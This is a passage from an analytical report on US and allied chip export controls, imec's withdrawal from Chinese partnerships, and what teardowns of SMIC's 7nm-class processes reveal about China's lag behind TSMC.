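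Until October 2022, Chinese chipmakers could also turn to Western toolmakers for help planning factories, installing machines and solving production problems. Industry sources told CSIS that this help sometimes included contract research on advanced manufacturing processes, either for Chinese clients or jointly with them. A company that lost access to imec around 2020 could therefore still buy some of the same kind of knowledge from equipment suppliers. The American rules of October 2022 ended most of this help for advanced chips, although help with older chips was still legal in November 2024. If imec's withdrawal had little effect at first, support from Western toolmakers may explain this as much as the work of Chinese institutes does. In that case, the loss of imec would have begun to matter more after 2022.

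### Why unreliable supply helps Chinese toolmakers

Exclusion might help Chinese toolmakers by changing chipmakers' incentives. A toolmaker improves its machines mainly by watching them run in a busy factory, but chipmakers do not want unproven machines on their production lines. For decades, Chinese chipmakers bought better machines from foreign toolmakers, who also got the production data and engineers' time.

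The threat of a cut-off changes that calculation. Let c be the extra cost of choosing the Chinese machine, including ruined wafers and time spent on repairs. Let p be the chance that foreign supply stops and L the loss if it does. A chipmaker that cares only about profit should buy the Chinese machine when

c < p × L

Suppose, for illustration, that the Chinese machine costs an extra $20 million over its life and a cut-off would cost $200 million. The chipmaker should switch once it puts the chance of a cut-off above 10%. If a few years of production data help the toolmaker halve the extra cost, the threshold falls to 5%. The chipmaker may then stay with its new supplier even if Washington relaxes the rules.

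In April 2026, US senators introduced the MATCH Act to press allies to control exports to named Chinese plants and servicing there, including for the immersion DUV machines that SMIC depends on. Chen reports that the Dutch government is trying to stop the bill, but a Chinese chipmaker ordering equipment still has to consider that it might pass.

The best example of this mechanism is Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a maker of memory chips. In 2019 it began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain because it feared American export controls, although no significant ones applied to it at the time. According to Nikkei Asia, as cited in *The True Impact*, more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time, and the company formed several major partnerships with Chinese toolmakers.

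Shivakumar and colleagues think the controls have done something subsidies could not, by "coordinating customer demand" with the plans of Chinese suppliers. American toolmakers told CSIS in 2025 that Chinese customers were designing their equipment out of new production lines. The toolmakers' sales in China were often still rising, but by much less than they would otherwise have expected.

Losing research ties seems less likely to produce the same response. A factory may have to stop production if it loses spare parts, but it can keep running without its place in a research programme. If SMIC's engineers could return to Leuven but the equipment rules stayed as they are, SMIC would be just as worried about its machines. Nearly all of the incentive would remain, so research exclusion can account for very little of it.

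Exclusion keeps some engineers and money at home, but the effect is probably small. Even the hundred people Philips sent to imec were only an eighth of the number who worked on YMTC's campaign.

### Funding and market share

The Chinese state has put a great deal of money into the chip industry. Shivakumar and colleagues estimate public funding since 2014 at about $150 billion, compared with $52.7 billion authorised by the American CHIPS Act. Techzine mentions a reported $30 billion for Huawei's chip plans alone. In July 2026 Shanghai announced funds for "choke point" technologies, for which China depends on foreign suppliers (Nurmamat, 2026, *Shanghai to launch 'choke point' tech funds, relax some pre-profit listing rules*).

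Despite this spending, Chinese companies supplied about 30% of the chips used in China, short of the government's target of 70% by the end of 2025.

China's progress in equipment is more impressive. *The True Impact* calculates that Chinese toolmakers had 9.6% of their home market in 2023, and cites an estimate of 15% from the research firm Bernstein. Shivakumar and colleagues give 25% for 2024 and 35% for 2025. The Chinese share has reached 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, the steps SMIC most needs for multi-patterning.

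The rise is probably real, but there are reasons to discount it. The earlier and later figures come from different estimates, which may not count the same things. Shivakumar and colleagues also think the gains "probably reflect sales of equipment serving the mature nodes". They cite the toolmaker Naura, which supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28nm production. They write that the 35% share beats an official target of 30% for 2025, but it does not show that China met that target. The share covers all equipment, most of it for older chips, while the target in the 2015 government roadmap that *The True Impact* summarises applied to equipment for 20nm to 14nm processes.

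Stockpiling also distorts the shares. Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy foreign machines before the next round of controls, and in July 2024 ASML's chief executive expected these purchases to fall. If, for example, Chinese toolmakers sold $5 billion of equipment in each of two years while foreign sales fell from $35 billion to $15 billion, the Chinese share would double from 12.5% to 25% even though Chinese sales had not grown. Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly, so this effect could explain only part of the increase in their share.

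China's push for self-sufficiency predates the controls. China launched large state projects in 2006 and set detailed equipment targets in a 2015 roadmap, including a Chinese immersion DUV machine before 2025 and a Chinese EUV machine before 2030. CSIS also collected the research budgets of China's eight largest listed toolmakers. These budgets grew extremely fast from 2015, but their growth has slowed somewhat since 2021. If the 2022 controls had set off a boom, growth should have sped up.

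According to CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, American officials in the early 2000s talked of keeping China "two generations behind" in processors, and one result was that China tried harder to build its own industry. Yet about twenty years later, China still bought at least 85% of its chipmaking equipment abroad.

### The chokepoints report of September 2026

In early September 2026, TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* seemed to settle several years of this debate. The article uses figures from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which TechRadar took from a South China Morning Post report. Morgan Stanley's analysts looked at 229 companies that listed on the Star Market, Shanghai's stock market for technology companies, between 2022 and 2026, and sorted them by whether each was targeting one of China's chokepoints.

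About one in five of the 2026 listings (21 companies) fell into this group, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21, 19 were closely tied to the chip supply chain. The analysts also judged that around 60% of the year's new companies contributed to self-sufficiency more broadly, up from 41%.

The absolute numbers are small. If 21 companies were a fifth of the 2026 listings, there were about 105 listings that year, which leaves at most 124 for 2022. Fewer than a tenth of those is at most twelve companies, so the headline depends on an increase of perhaps ten.

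More importantly, the analysts counted companies that were trying to remove a chokepoint. A company can list on the stock market years before its machine works well enough for an advanced factory, and some companies never reach that point. The figures therefore don't support the claim that controls "helped China iron out" any particular dependence.

The number of listings also depends on what regulators allow. Beijing was promoting stock-market listings by chip and AI companies in 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound* (2026), and Shanghai was relaxing its rules for companies that had not yet made a profit. Policy then tightened, and Yicai Global's *China's IPO Market Cools in Second Half* reported in November that the mainland exchanges had accepted only six new applications since July, after 242 in the first half of the year, and that more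 reviews were ending without a listing, particularly for chip companies. This drop does not reflect a decline in the ability of China's engineers. Few people doubted that investors and officials want substitutes for foreign technology, and the number of listings is reasonable evidence that they do.

### What the five-year plans promise

China's 13th five-year plan, for 2016 to 2020, came with a separate programme for international cooperation in science and technology, but the 14th and 15th, which run to 2030, did not. This change is sometimes cited as evidence that Beijing no longer needs foreign research partners. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours diplomatic restraint, warns against reading it as a withdrawal in *China's Evolving Strategy for International Science and Technology Cooperation*.

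The plans support that warning. The 14th has a section called "Actively Promoting Open Cooperation in Science and Technology", and the 15th has one on a "new pattern" of open cooperation. Only the stand-alone programme disappeared. Many ministries now share responsibility for foreign cooperation, and officials judge it by what it adds to China's own capabilities. In a speech in April 2026, Xi called for more original Chinese research and closer integration with the world's innovation networks.

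China's government evidently still values foreign research partners, which counts against the view that losing them does China no harm. It has looked for new ones, and by 2025 it reported more than 70 joint laboratories with countries in its Belt and Road programme. These laboratories concentrate on subjects such as crop breeding, water management and infectious disease, and they cannot replace a pilot line that runs ASML's latest machines.

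### More motive but less help

*The True Impact* makes the most useful reply to the backfire argument by separating the desire for self-sufficiency from the ability to achieve it. The American measures of 2018 to 2020 frightened Chinese companies and officials but left them free to buy foreign components and advice, so on this reading they had more reason to become self-sufficient and could still get foreign help. The controls of 2022 and 2023 removed much of that help when the desire for self-sufficiency was already close to its maximum. This would explain why toolmakers' research budgets grew more slowly afterwards, although the study notes that stockpiling of foreign machines could explain it too.

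China has also made rapid progress in industries where no controls provoked it. The United States did not restrict equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the equipment. Tesla worked closely with local suppliers when it expanded into Chinese manufacturing from late 2018. More than 60 of them joined its global supply chain, and they now sell to its competitors. The New York Times reported in 2024 that most of Tesla's early Chinese employees had moved to rival Chinese companies. Chips are much harder to make than solar cells, and CSIS does not claim that controls would have stopped either industry. But a Chinese company might have gained in a similar way from sending engineers to imec, and the Tesla case suggests that close collaboration can also speed up China's progress.

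The backfire argument applies less well to research exclusion than to the equipment bans. Exclusion takes away help and adds little to a fear that Chinese chipmakers already had. To show that exclusion speeds China up, critics would need to find Chinese joint research that started because the consortia closed to China and that taught engineers more than the consortia would have. Their evidence so far is about machines, money and market share.

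## What exclusion costs Western institutes

Excluding Chinese partners might slow China a little and still not be worthwhile if Western institutes lose too much by it. Jo De Boeck, an executive vice president at imec, told CEPA that global collaboration was "crucial to drive innovation" in the chip industry. Imec is the best institute to examine for such losses because it has given up nearly all its Chinese partners. It could have lost income, good researchers, or influence over the industry's direction.

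### Imec's income

Imec's revenue rose while it was winding down its Chinese work, from €941 million in 2023 to about €1 billion in 2024 and a reported €1.2 billion in 2025. Most of this revenue comes from companies. The Egmont Institute (2025), a Belgian think tank, put their share at more than 75%, while imec's profile on the Belgian Economic Mission's website gives 70% for 2024.

No figure has been found for how much Chinese companies paid imec before the wind-down. The totals, which are only a rough guide, suggest that all companies together paid about €706 million in 2023 and €700 million in 2024, which would mean that public money supplied all of the growth in 2024. But the 2024 figures are heavily rounded, so companies could have paid anywhere from about €640 million to €760 million that year. They paid more in 2025 than in 2023 if their share of the total stayed above 59%, which seems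 likely.

These years also do not cover the first part of the withdrawal. If imec closed its leading-edge programmes to Huawei and SMIC between 2019 and 2021, most of their fees had probably gone by 2023. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Van den hove insisted in July 2021 that political tensions had not harmed imec's research capacity. He had an incentive to say so, but his claim is supported by imec's growth since then, from about 4,500 staff, including research students, to more than 6,600.

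Imec might have grown faster with Chinese members, so its growth does not prove that exclusion cost it nothing. The income it has given up includes future fees from Chinese companies, which could easily exceed what they paid in the past. Chinese toolmakers in particular are much larger than they were in 2018. Imec also has few other sources of big new customers. Van den hove told CSIS that the cost of advanced manufacturing meant only the largest companies could still compete.

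On the other hand, the conditions of the CHIPS Act made it very hard for imec to keep both its Chinese members and the four big partners that had won American subsidies. Losing those four to keep a Chinese partner would have been a bad trade, even if that partner paid as much as Intel. Imec was also seeking European subsidies at the time, and van Gerven expected governments to attach conditions to them. So imec probably gave up little income by choice, since American law had already made most of what it lost too expensive to keep.

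### The money that came instead

The largest new sum is the €2.5 billion package of May 2024 for NanoIC, a pilot line for chips beyond the 2nm node. Flanders and the European Commission are providing €1.4 billion of it, according to Belga News Agency's *Imec raises €2.5 billion for pilot line advanced chip technology*. The other €1.1 billion comes from industrial partners, including ASML. A spokeswoman told the Belgian trade publication Computable that ASML's contribution was significant. The plans add 4,000 square metres of clean room to imec's existing 13,000, according to Wessner and Howell. They also include nearly 100 new machines.

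Suppose that Chinese partners had once supplied 5% of imec's income from companies, or about €35 million a year at the 2023 level. The public part of the package alone would cover that loss for forty years, or for twenty if the share had been 10%. Both percentages are invented, but China's share would have to have been very large for the package to be small by comparison.

The comparison makes the package look better than it is, though, for two reasons. The money is tied to one facility, whereas a partner's yearly fees help pay for researchers and running costs. Some of the public money would also have gone to research anyway. The Egmont Institute calculates that about 53% of the funding for the EU's Chips Act comes from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund. Fees from Chinese companies added to Europe's total research spending, but a grant moved from Horizon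 Europe to imec comes at the expense of another European laboratory.

Allied companies and governments have provided more money. Rapidus, a company set up to bring advanced chipmaking back to Japan, relies heavily on imec's research for its planned 2nm chips, so it comes closest to directly replacing a lost Chinese chipmaker. The toolmaker Tokyo Electron has extended its partnership, and the German optics company ZEISS is investing more in the pilot line, according to imec.

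Other new partners want different kinds of work from imec. Spain and Andalusia are supporting a clean room in Málaga for specialty components. Germany and the state of Baden-Württemberg support an office in Heilbronn that works on chips for cars, and imec plans a research hub in Qatar focused on chip design. Japan's economy ministry is backing a team in Hokkaido that works on optical links between chips and should grow to about 15 people over five years, according to Evertiq's *Imec sets up first R&D base in Japan, in Hokkaido* (2026).

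These projects bring in income, but they do little for research on advanced transistors, and each one gives imec's managers another site to run. In 2024, Van den hove warned CSIS that national chip programmes would slow innovation by duplicating each other's work if every region tried to keep everything under its own control. He still wanted cooperation to stay among "like-minded partners", so he was not arguing for China's return. But an institute that replaces foreign members with regional governments becomes more exposed to this duplication.

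### Lost chip sales are a different cost

Many warnings about the cost of restrictions concern chips that Western companies can no longer sell to China. Losing those sales is separate from losing research partners. A company barred from selling to SMIC can still have engineers who meet SMIC's at a consortium, and a company can also keep selling to SMIC after that contact ends.

The largest figures come from ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, a 2025 study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. It models a hypothetical "full decoupling" in which American chip companies lose all their Chinese sales, worth about $77 billion in 2024. These companies spend 17.7% of their revenue on research and development, and the model assumes that they would keep doing so:

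lost research spending = 0.177 × $76.7 billion ≈ $13.6 billion a year

In the more severe case, American companies' research spending falls by almost a quarter from the $56.2 billion they spent in 2024. In a milder case, where they lose only a tenth of their Chinese sales because of Entity Listings, it falls by about $1.4 billion.

The model includes only sales, so neither number applies to imec's decision. If a Chinese company left every Western consortium but kept buying American chips, the model would show no loss. It also doesn't show whether full decoupling would hurt imec, because some of imec's biggest partners are among the companies that would pick up the lost American sales. South Korean companies would gain about $21 billion of those sales, European companies $15 billion and Taiwanese companies $14 billion.

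The reassuring evidence has the same limitation. In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher studied 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries. He used their calls with investors to identify which companies the controls had affected, then compared the two groups' research spending in the two years before and after each round of controls. After the United States added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, both groups raised spending by about 30%. After the controls of October 2022, the affected companies raised theirs by 68% and the others by 27%. Schumacher found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation.

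Schumacher does not suggest that the controls caused the faster growth. The affected companies sold the most advanced chips and machines, so they also gained most from the AI boom. Another possible reason he gives is that they kept working with their most innovative customers and suppliers. Because his study covers companies whose most valuable research relationships survived, it cannot show what happens when a research relationship ends. It also leaves out institutes and universities.

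### Students and engineers

Losing Chinese engineers and doctoral students could do more harm than losing Chinese fees, because Europe is short of chip specialists. The Egmont Institute cites an estimate that Europe needs about 600,000 specialised workers to meet its 2030 production goals but will have only 250,000. In its *Annual and sustainability report 2025* (2026), imec calls access to highly specialised people "a permanent risk and challenge".

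The estimate of 350,000 missing workers is probably too high. It depends on Europe building the factories it has planned, but CEPA describes several of them as delayed, including Intel's in Magdeburg. The estimate also includes technicians and assembly workers, and a shortage of technicians in Dresden does not make it harder for imec to hire a photoresist chemist with a doctorate.

Imec's recruitment has gone well. In November 2023 it had a workforce of about 5,500 and, according to Wessner and Howell, expected to add nearly 2,000 people by 2035. By the end of 2025 it had added about 1,000. The share of its researchers from outside the EU also rose from 25% to 34% in five years, according to Belga News Agency's *One in three Imec researchers comes from outside the EU*. That was a larger rise than at the three other Flemish research centres in the article.

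These figures do not show Chinese researchers separately, so their number could have fallen while the total rose. The same uncertainty applies to imec's roughly 850 doctoral students. Imec was still taking part in a scholarship programme for Chinese postdoctoral researchers in 2021, after American controls had begun to close its work to Chinese companies, so individual researchers seem to have kept their access longer than companies did. Flanders has since barred new joint projects with seven Chinese universities linked to the defence industry, but the ban does not cover hiring their graduates.

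A simple model shows where a smaller pool of applicants would hurt. Suppose an institute always hires the best of N applicants, whose abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The best of them will on average score

100 × N / (N + 1)

If applicants' scores are uniformly random between 0 and 100 and an institute hires the top scorer, turning away 20 of 100 applicants because of their nationality lowers the expected score of the person hired from 99.0 to 98.8, while turning away one of two lowers it from 67 to 50. Screening should therefore mainly harm narrow specialities with very few candidates. The harm would be greater if Chinese applicants were better than average, which is plausible in fields where China trains many of the world's specialists.

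Hosting foreign researchers also carries a risk of espionage, which exclusion reduces. Belgium expelled a Chinese researcher at imec on suspicion of espionage, a case that became public in 2018. Van den hove confirmed it to Bloomberg in the interview that The Japan Times carried. He added that imec had dealt with other people who broke its rules, not all from one country. Screening by nationality would miss some of them and turn away many researchers who would have done nothing wrong.

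### What happened to American scientists with Chinese colleagues

The best measurement of the harm to Western researchers comes from the life sciences. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, began investigating scientists suspected of hiding foreign ties, mostly to China. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examines what followed, using the 2010–2021 publications of more than 113,000 scientists.

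They compared American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with others who had worked with colleagues elsewhere abroad. The estimate is a difference between two changes:

effect = (change for those with Chinese ties) − (change for those with other foreign ties)

For example, if the first group went from 5.0 to 5.2 papers a year and the second from 5.0 to 5.6, the estimated effect would be a loss of 0.4 papers a year, even though both groups published more than before. This method removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a change in how many papers journals accept.

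After the investigations began, scientists with Chinese ties became less productive relative to the others. The gap was clearer when Jia and her co-authors accounted for the papers' influence. It was larger in fields that had received more NIH money and in which scientists had collaborated more with China. This is what we would expect if the investigations caused the gap, because scientists in those fields had more to fear from the NIH and more joint work to lose.

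Some of the gap may have other causes. The last two years of data fall during the pandemic, when China kept its borders closed for longer than most countries, so projects with Chinese partners may have suffered more than other international projects. The NIH also put scientists under suspicion as well as ending collaborations, and fear of losing a grant or a job may itself make a scientist work less well.

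This evidence is a serious warning for American universities facing the planned NSF rule. Their chip researchers also depend on federal grants and may also drop permitted work because they are unsure what "collaboration" means. It is weaker evidence about imec, whose managers planned the withdrawal and had other companies ready to fund the work, whereas a biologist whose Chinese colleague holds a unique set of patient samples may have nobody else to turn to.

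### A say in the industry's direction

An institute also learns from its members. A company's choice of programmes shows what it expects to need in several years, and the questions its engineers ask in the clean room show what they find difficult. Imec no longer learns this about Chinese chipmakers. The loss was probably small around 2020, when SMIC was well behind the frontier and may never have belonged to the core programmes. It could grow if Chinese engineers become unusually good at making fine patterns with DUV machines, because Western engineers will have fewer chances to learn from them.

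Members also help decide what the industry works on. Imec's annual report says that its contact with partners, through steering committees, twice-yearly technical weeks and partners' engineers permanently on site, "defines the imec roadmap". The roadmap is a shared timetable for new materials, machines and transistor designs. Van den hove told CSIS that imec screens many options for each manufacturing step and narrows them down, usually three or four generations before production. Suppliers then know what to have ready and when.

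When Chinese chipmakers are excluded from joint research, Western suppliers get less warning of what those chipmakers will want to buy, and Chinese suppliers have a better chance of winning the orders. But exclusion from research can explain only part of this. Much of imec's roadmap is designed for users with EUV machines, so the equipment ban would have pushed China onto a separate path even if SMIC's engineers had stayed at imec.

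The loss of leverage is harder to dismiss. Once Europe expels a member, it can no longer use the threat of expulsion against it. CEPA calls imec's facilities a European "choke point" and wants Europe to use them both against China's chip ambitions and in its disputes with the Trump administration. After expulsion, Europe can only offer to let Chinese companies back in. Beijing might value that offer, given how much foreign cooperation still features in its five-year plans. But imec has promised to follow American export rules, so in practice Washington would have to approve the offer.

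The Egmont Institute makes the related complaint that imec sided with Washington and that Belgian policymakers "had no purview in that decision". The second claim goes too far. The institute's source is Van den hove's CSIS interview, in which he called the decision voluntary but did not discuss the role of Belgian politicians. Van Gerven reports that Jo Brouns, then economy minister of Flanders, had said imec must focus mainly on like-minded countries, and Brouns's ministry oversees imec. The institute's claim that imec depends increasingly on companies outside the EU is better supported. Exclusion adds to this dependence by removing a large group of customers who had no reason to support American policy.

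In return, imec has gained trust among its allies. In March 2025, ASML agreed to put its whole range of machines in the new pilot line, including its most advanced EUV scanner, which it cannot sell to China. ASML would have found this much harder to agree to if engineers from Chinese chipmakers had been working in the same clean room. In I-Connect007's *Imec, Tokyo Electron Extend Partnership to Accelerate the Development of Beyond-2nm Nodes*, Van den hove says the agreement with Tokyo Electron will also bring insights that help the pilot line. Imec's annual report notes that partners' demands for data security increasingly affect whether it can win and keep collaborations.

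It is hard to say how much of this trust imec owes to its break with China. ASML and most of its other large partners were already partners when imec still welcomed Chinese companies, so the break probably did more to keep them than to attract them. Van den hove liked to call imec "the Switzerland of semiconductors". When he used the phrase in 2024, he listed the United States, Europe, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but not China. Imec can still be neutral between Intel and Samsung, and none of its main partners appears to want more neutrality than that.

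## What SMIC's 7nm-class chips show

Excluding Chinese companies seems to have done imec little harm, so the case for exclusion depends largely on whether it has slowed those companies at all. People who doubt it often point to SMIC. In 2019 the United States persuaded the Dutch government to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China. In December 2020 it put SMIC on the Entity List, and imec probably closed its leading-edge programmes to the company at around the same time. SMIC has still sold chips from three successive 7nm-class processes.

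### From the 2015 venture to N+3

In the summer of 2015, SMIC was a couple of generations behind the leaders. Its most advanced mass production was at 40/45nm, and it was still developing 28nm with customers, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2015). Electronics360's *SMIC, Qualcomm, IMEC in 14nm Process Development Deal* (2015) reported that Intel and Samsung were already selling 16nm and 14nm chips and that TSMC was close to doing so. These chips used a new kind of transistor, the FinFET. The channel that carries its current is a thin fin standing up from the silicon, and the gate wraps around three sides of the fin.

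That June, SMIC, Huawei, Qualcomm and imec agreed to set up a research company in Shanghai. They signed in Beijing's Great Hall of the People, in front of China's leader and the king of Belgium. SMIC (2015) announced that the new company would develop a 14nm process on SMIC's production line, "based on imec's state-of-the-art knowhow". SMIC held most of the shares and could license the results for the rest of its business. The venture was therefore much closer to production than imec's usual joint programmes, and aimed at a node that other companies had already reached.

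It is unclear how much SMIC learned from imec. Van den hove called imec's investment "very, very small" and said imec was supporting the 14nm work "very strictly following export controls", according to DV Hardware. Reporters at the press conference asked whether the process would use FinFETs, but imec's representatives were not allowed to answer, according to a writer for the industry blog SemiWiki who was there. But Qualcomm's president said in the written announcement that the venture would help China build "capability in FinFET technology".

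TrendForce expected SMIC to wait three to five years for results. It also thought that imec was strong in early research but had little experience of mass production, and that Huawei and Qualcomm might hold back because they competed in phone chips.

SMIC began 14nm production in August 2019, according to a news report that McGuire cites. That was just over four years after the signing and ahead of the Chinese government's 2020 goal. Imec may have helped, but SMIC had other sources of FinFET experience by then, including Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director it hired in 2017. By July 2021 Bloomberg was describing imec's part in the venture as over.

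SMIC's first 7nm-class process, N+1, came to light in 2022. That summer, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that SMIC was shipping chips made with it, according to a later paper by the firm's staff, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). The chip was a bitcoin miner that had probably been on sale since July 2021. Bitcoin miners repeat one small calculating unit many times, so they are easier to design than phone processors and can still be sold if a few units fail.

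The second process, N+2, was more impressive. SMIC used it to make the Kirin 9000S, the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, released in September 2023. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart and sells its findings, analysed the chip. Its *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* describes N+2 as the most advanced process without EUV that the firm had identified in a commercial product from a Chinese foundry. The chip was still a step backwards for Huawei, because TSMC had made the Kirin 9000 of 2020 on N5, its 5nm process, before American controls ended that business.

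N+3 followed in the Kirin 9030, which Huawei put in its Mate 80 phones in late 2025. N+3 is still the newest SMIC process that anyone has found in a product. Huawei launched another processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, on 7 September 2026. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that it consists of two chips bonded together, one made on N+3 and the other on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

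Huawei says its new Kirin 9050 Pro has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the Kirin 9030 Pro (Li and Ma, 2026, *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip, boosting flagship mobile phone performance*). Huawei gets the higher figure by stacking two layers and counting the transistors in both but the area of only one, so the increase is not evidence of a finer manufacturing process.

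### What the teardowns found inside N+3

Analysts examine a process by buying a phone, cutting thin slices out of its processor and measuring them under an electron microscope. After months of speculation that the Kirin 9030 might be a 5nm chip, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), published on 11 December, found that N+3 was denser than N+2 but "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3 more favourably, as approaching 5nm-class performance. The company sells the underlying measurements to subscribers.

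STEEL Team and colleagues published their analysis in June 2026. They compared the Kirin 9030 Pro with a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, an improved version of N7. The most quoted result is that N+3's finest wires repeat every 32.5nm, compared with 36nm in Intel's newest laptop processors, which use its 18A process. The tighter spacing doesn't put SMIC ahead of Intel. These wires only connect transistors within a small block of circuitry, and Intel can space them more loosely because 18A delivers power from the back of the wafer. By the team's measure, N+3's transistor density is 38% below that of the densest version of 18A.

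That measure depends mainly on two lengths. Designers build logic from standard cells, small blocks that all have the same height, and the width of a cell depends on the distance between neighbouring gates. For cells with similar layouts,

density ∝ 1 / (gate pitch × cell height)

SMIC's N+3 and TSMC's N6 both have a gate pitch of 57nm. N+3's cells are 228nm high and N6's are 240nm, so N+3 should be about 5% denser, which matches its actual density. The same calculation gives an estimate of N+2's density.

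| | N+2 | N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63nm | 57nm | 57nm |
| Cell height | 252nm | 228nm | 240nm |
| Spacing of the finest wires | 40nm | 32.5nm | about 40nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 (calculated) | 113.4 | 107.7 |

SMIC increased its transistor density by about 22% between 2023 and 2025. It would need roughly another 22% to match TSMC's N5, which has about 138 million transistors per square millimetre.

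SMIC got this far without EUV by patterning more aggressively. N+3's fins are 32nm apart, which suggests that SMIC prints lines 128nm apart and uses thin films to double them twice. It also appears to use quadruple patterning for the finest wires, whereas N6's wires need only double patterning. SMIC also saves space by placing each gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, which TSMC doesn't do on N6.

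The fins are the most interesting evidence of SMIC's know-how. On N+3 they are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6, and their tops are less rounded. A tall, narrow fin carries more current and gives the gate better control over it, but it breaks more easily and is harder to etch evenly. SMIC's engineers are clearly good at making fins, one of the steps a chipmaker without EUV most needs to master. The measurements come from only a few slices, though, so they don't show whether all the fins on a wafer are equally good.

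The finished chip is less impressive. STEEL Team and colleagues found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt, which is more than five times as much work for the same energy. SMIC is only partly responsible for this gap. Apple uses a much newer process from TSMC, but its core designs are also several years ahead of Huawei's. Apple's M1, which TSMC made on N5 in 2020, has a 4.5-watt core that is 57% faster than Huawei's, and some of that advantage also comes from design.

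### Yield, cost and volume

A teardown lab examines chips that worked. It cannot tell how many others SMIC threw away, so the evidence on yield is indirect.

The extra patterning almost certainly makes N+3 expensive, and STEEL Team and colleagues conclude that it doesn't match N6 on cost or maturity. In *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, the German news site Heise says N+3 is probably viable only with subsidies. It also points to a problem with alignment. ASML's newest DUV machines can align one exposure with another to within a nanometre, but ASML cannot sell them to China. The model it can sell has an error of 1.6nm, about a tenth of the half-pitch of N+3's finest wires. Patterning with thin films avoids some of this error because the films set the lines' positions, but later masks still have to cut the lines in the right places.

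SMIC's accounts don't show whether N+3 is profitable. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its net profit more than doubled from a year earlier, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). But SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the better-than-expected sales to AI-related demand for power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, few of which need a 7nm-class process. SMIC could therefore make a good profit overall from its older processes while losing money on N+3.

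Huawei uses the stacked Kirin 9050 Pro only in its most expensive phones and gives the standard Mate 90 a version of the 2025 chip. *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), quotes an online analyst who takes this as a sign that few of the finished stacks work. The simple yield formula shows why that is plausible. The Kirin 9030 Pro measures about 1.4 cm², and at 0.5 defects per cm², half of such chips would work. The 9050 Pro needs two good chips of 1.2 cm² each. At the same defect rate, 55% of the single chips would work, but only 30% of the pairs.

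If Huawei can test the chips before bonding them, it can throw out the bad ones and get a much higher yield. Like other phone makers, it may also reserve the new processor for expensive phones simply because buyers will pay more for it. The hint is therefore weak, and the defect rates in the example are invented.

There is more evidence about volume, but most of it concerns capacity. McGuire testified that China bought 90 of ASML's immersion DUV machines in 2024, after buying 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. He said China's largest 7nm production line is at SMIC South. SMIC planned to raise that subsidiary's registered capital from $6.5 billion to $10.1 billion, according to Electronics360's *Chinese foundry SMIC to take full control of SMNC* (2025), which calls the subsidiary SMSC. SMIC is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, and STEEL Team and colleagues say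 the government ordered this.

All this suggests output is growing. It doesn't show how many good chips come out, because many of the machines may be making older products and new lines take time to fill. In November 2025 McGuire still thought China could not make anything better than 7nm at scale. He estimated that the most advanced node at which it had enough capacity was five generations behind the frontier, which would be about 14nm by his count.

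Kirin phone processors are also a poor guide to how many AI chips SMIC can make, because AI chips are bigger and defects spoil a much larger share of them.

### How far SMIC is behind TSMC

SMIC's measured lag depends on which dates one compares. Production start dates track the engineering most closely, but companies announce them imprecisely, and SMIC hasn't announced its 7nm-class processes. The release of the first phone with a chip from each process is a more consistent milestone.

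| Step | Lag by start of production | Lag by first phone on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 16/14nm | About 4 years (mid-2015 to August 2019) | About 4½ years (September 2015 to spring 2020) |
| First 7nm-class process | About 3¼ years (April 2018 to July 2021) | About 5 years (September 2018 to September 2023) |
| Density like N6 | About 4½ years (late 2020 to mid-2025) | About 4¾ years (March 2021 to November 2025) |

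SMIC's 2021 and 2025 production dates are estimates. The 2021 date is based on the bitcoin miner. If SMIC's 7nm-class production did not start until 2022, when analysts identified it, the lag was a little over four years. The 2025 date assumes that SMIC needed a few months to make the chips for the Mate 80.

Measured by when the first phone using each generation of chip went on sale, SMIC's lag stayed at four and a half to five years, before and after the restrictions. Measured by the start of production, SMIC seems to have caught up a little at 7nm and then fallen back, but that pattern depends heavily on counting a bitcoin miner as the first 7nm product.

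The table omits the steps that SMIC hasn't completed. TSMC's N5 chips were in phones by October 2020, including Huawei's Mate 40. As of December 2026, no known product uses an SMIC process of that density, so SMIC is already more than six years behind at 5nm. The lag grew only beyond the 7nm class.

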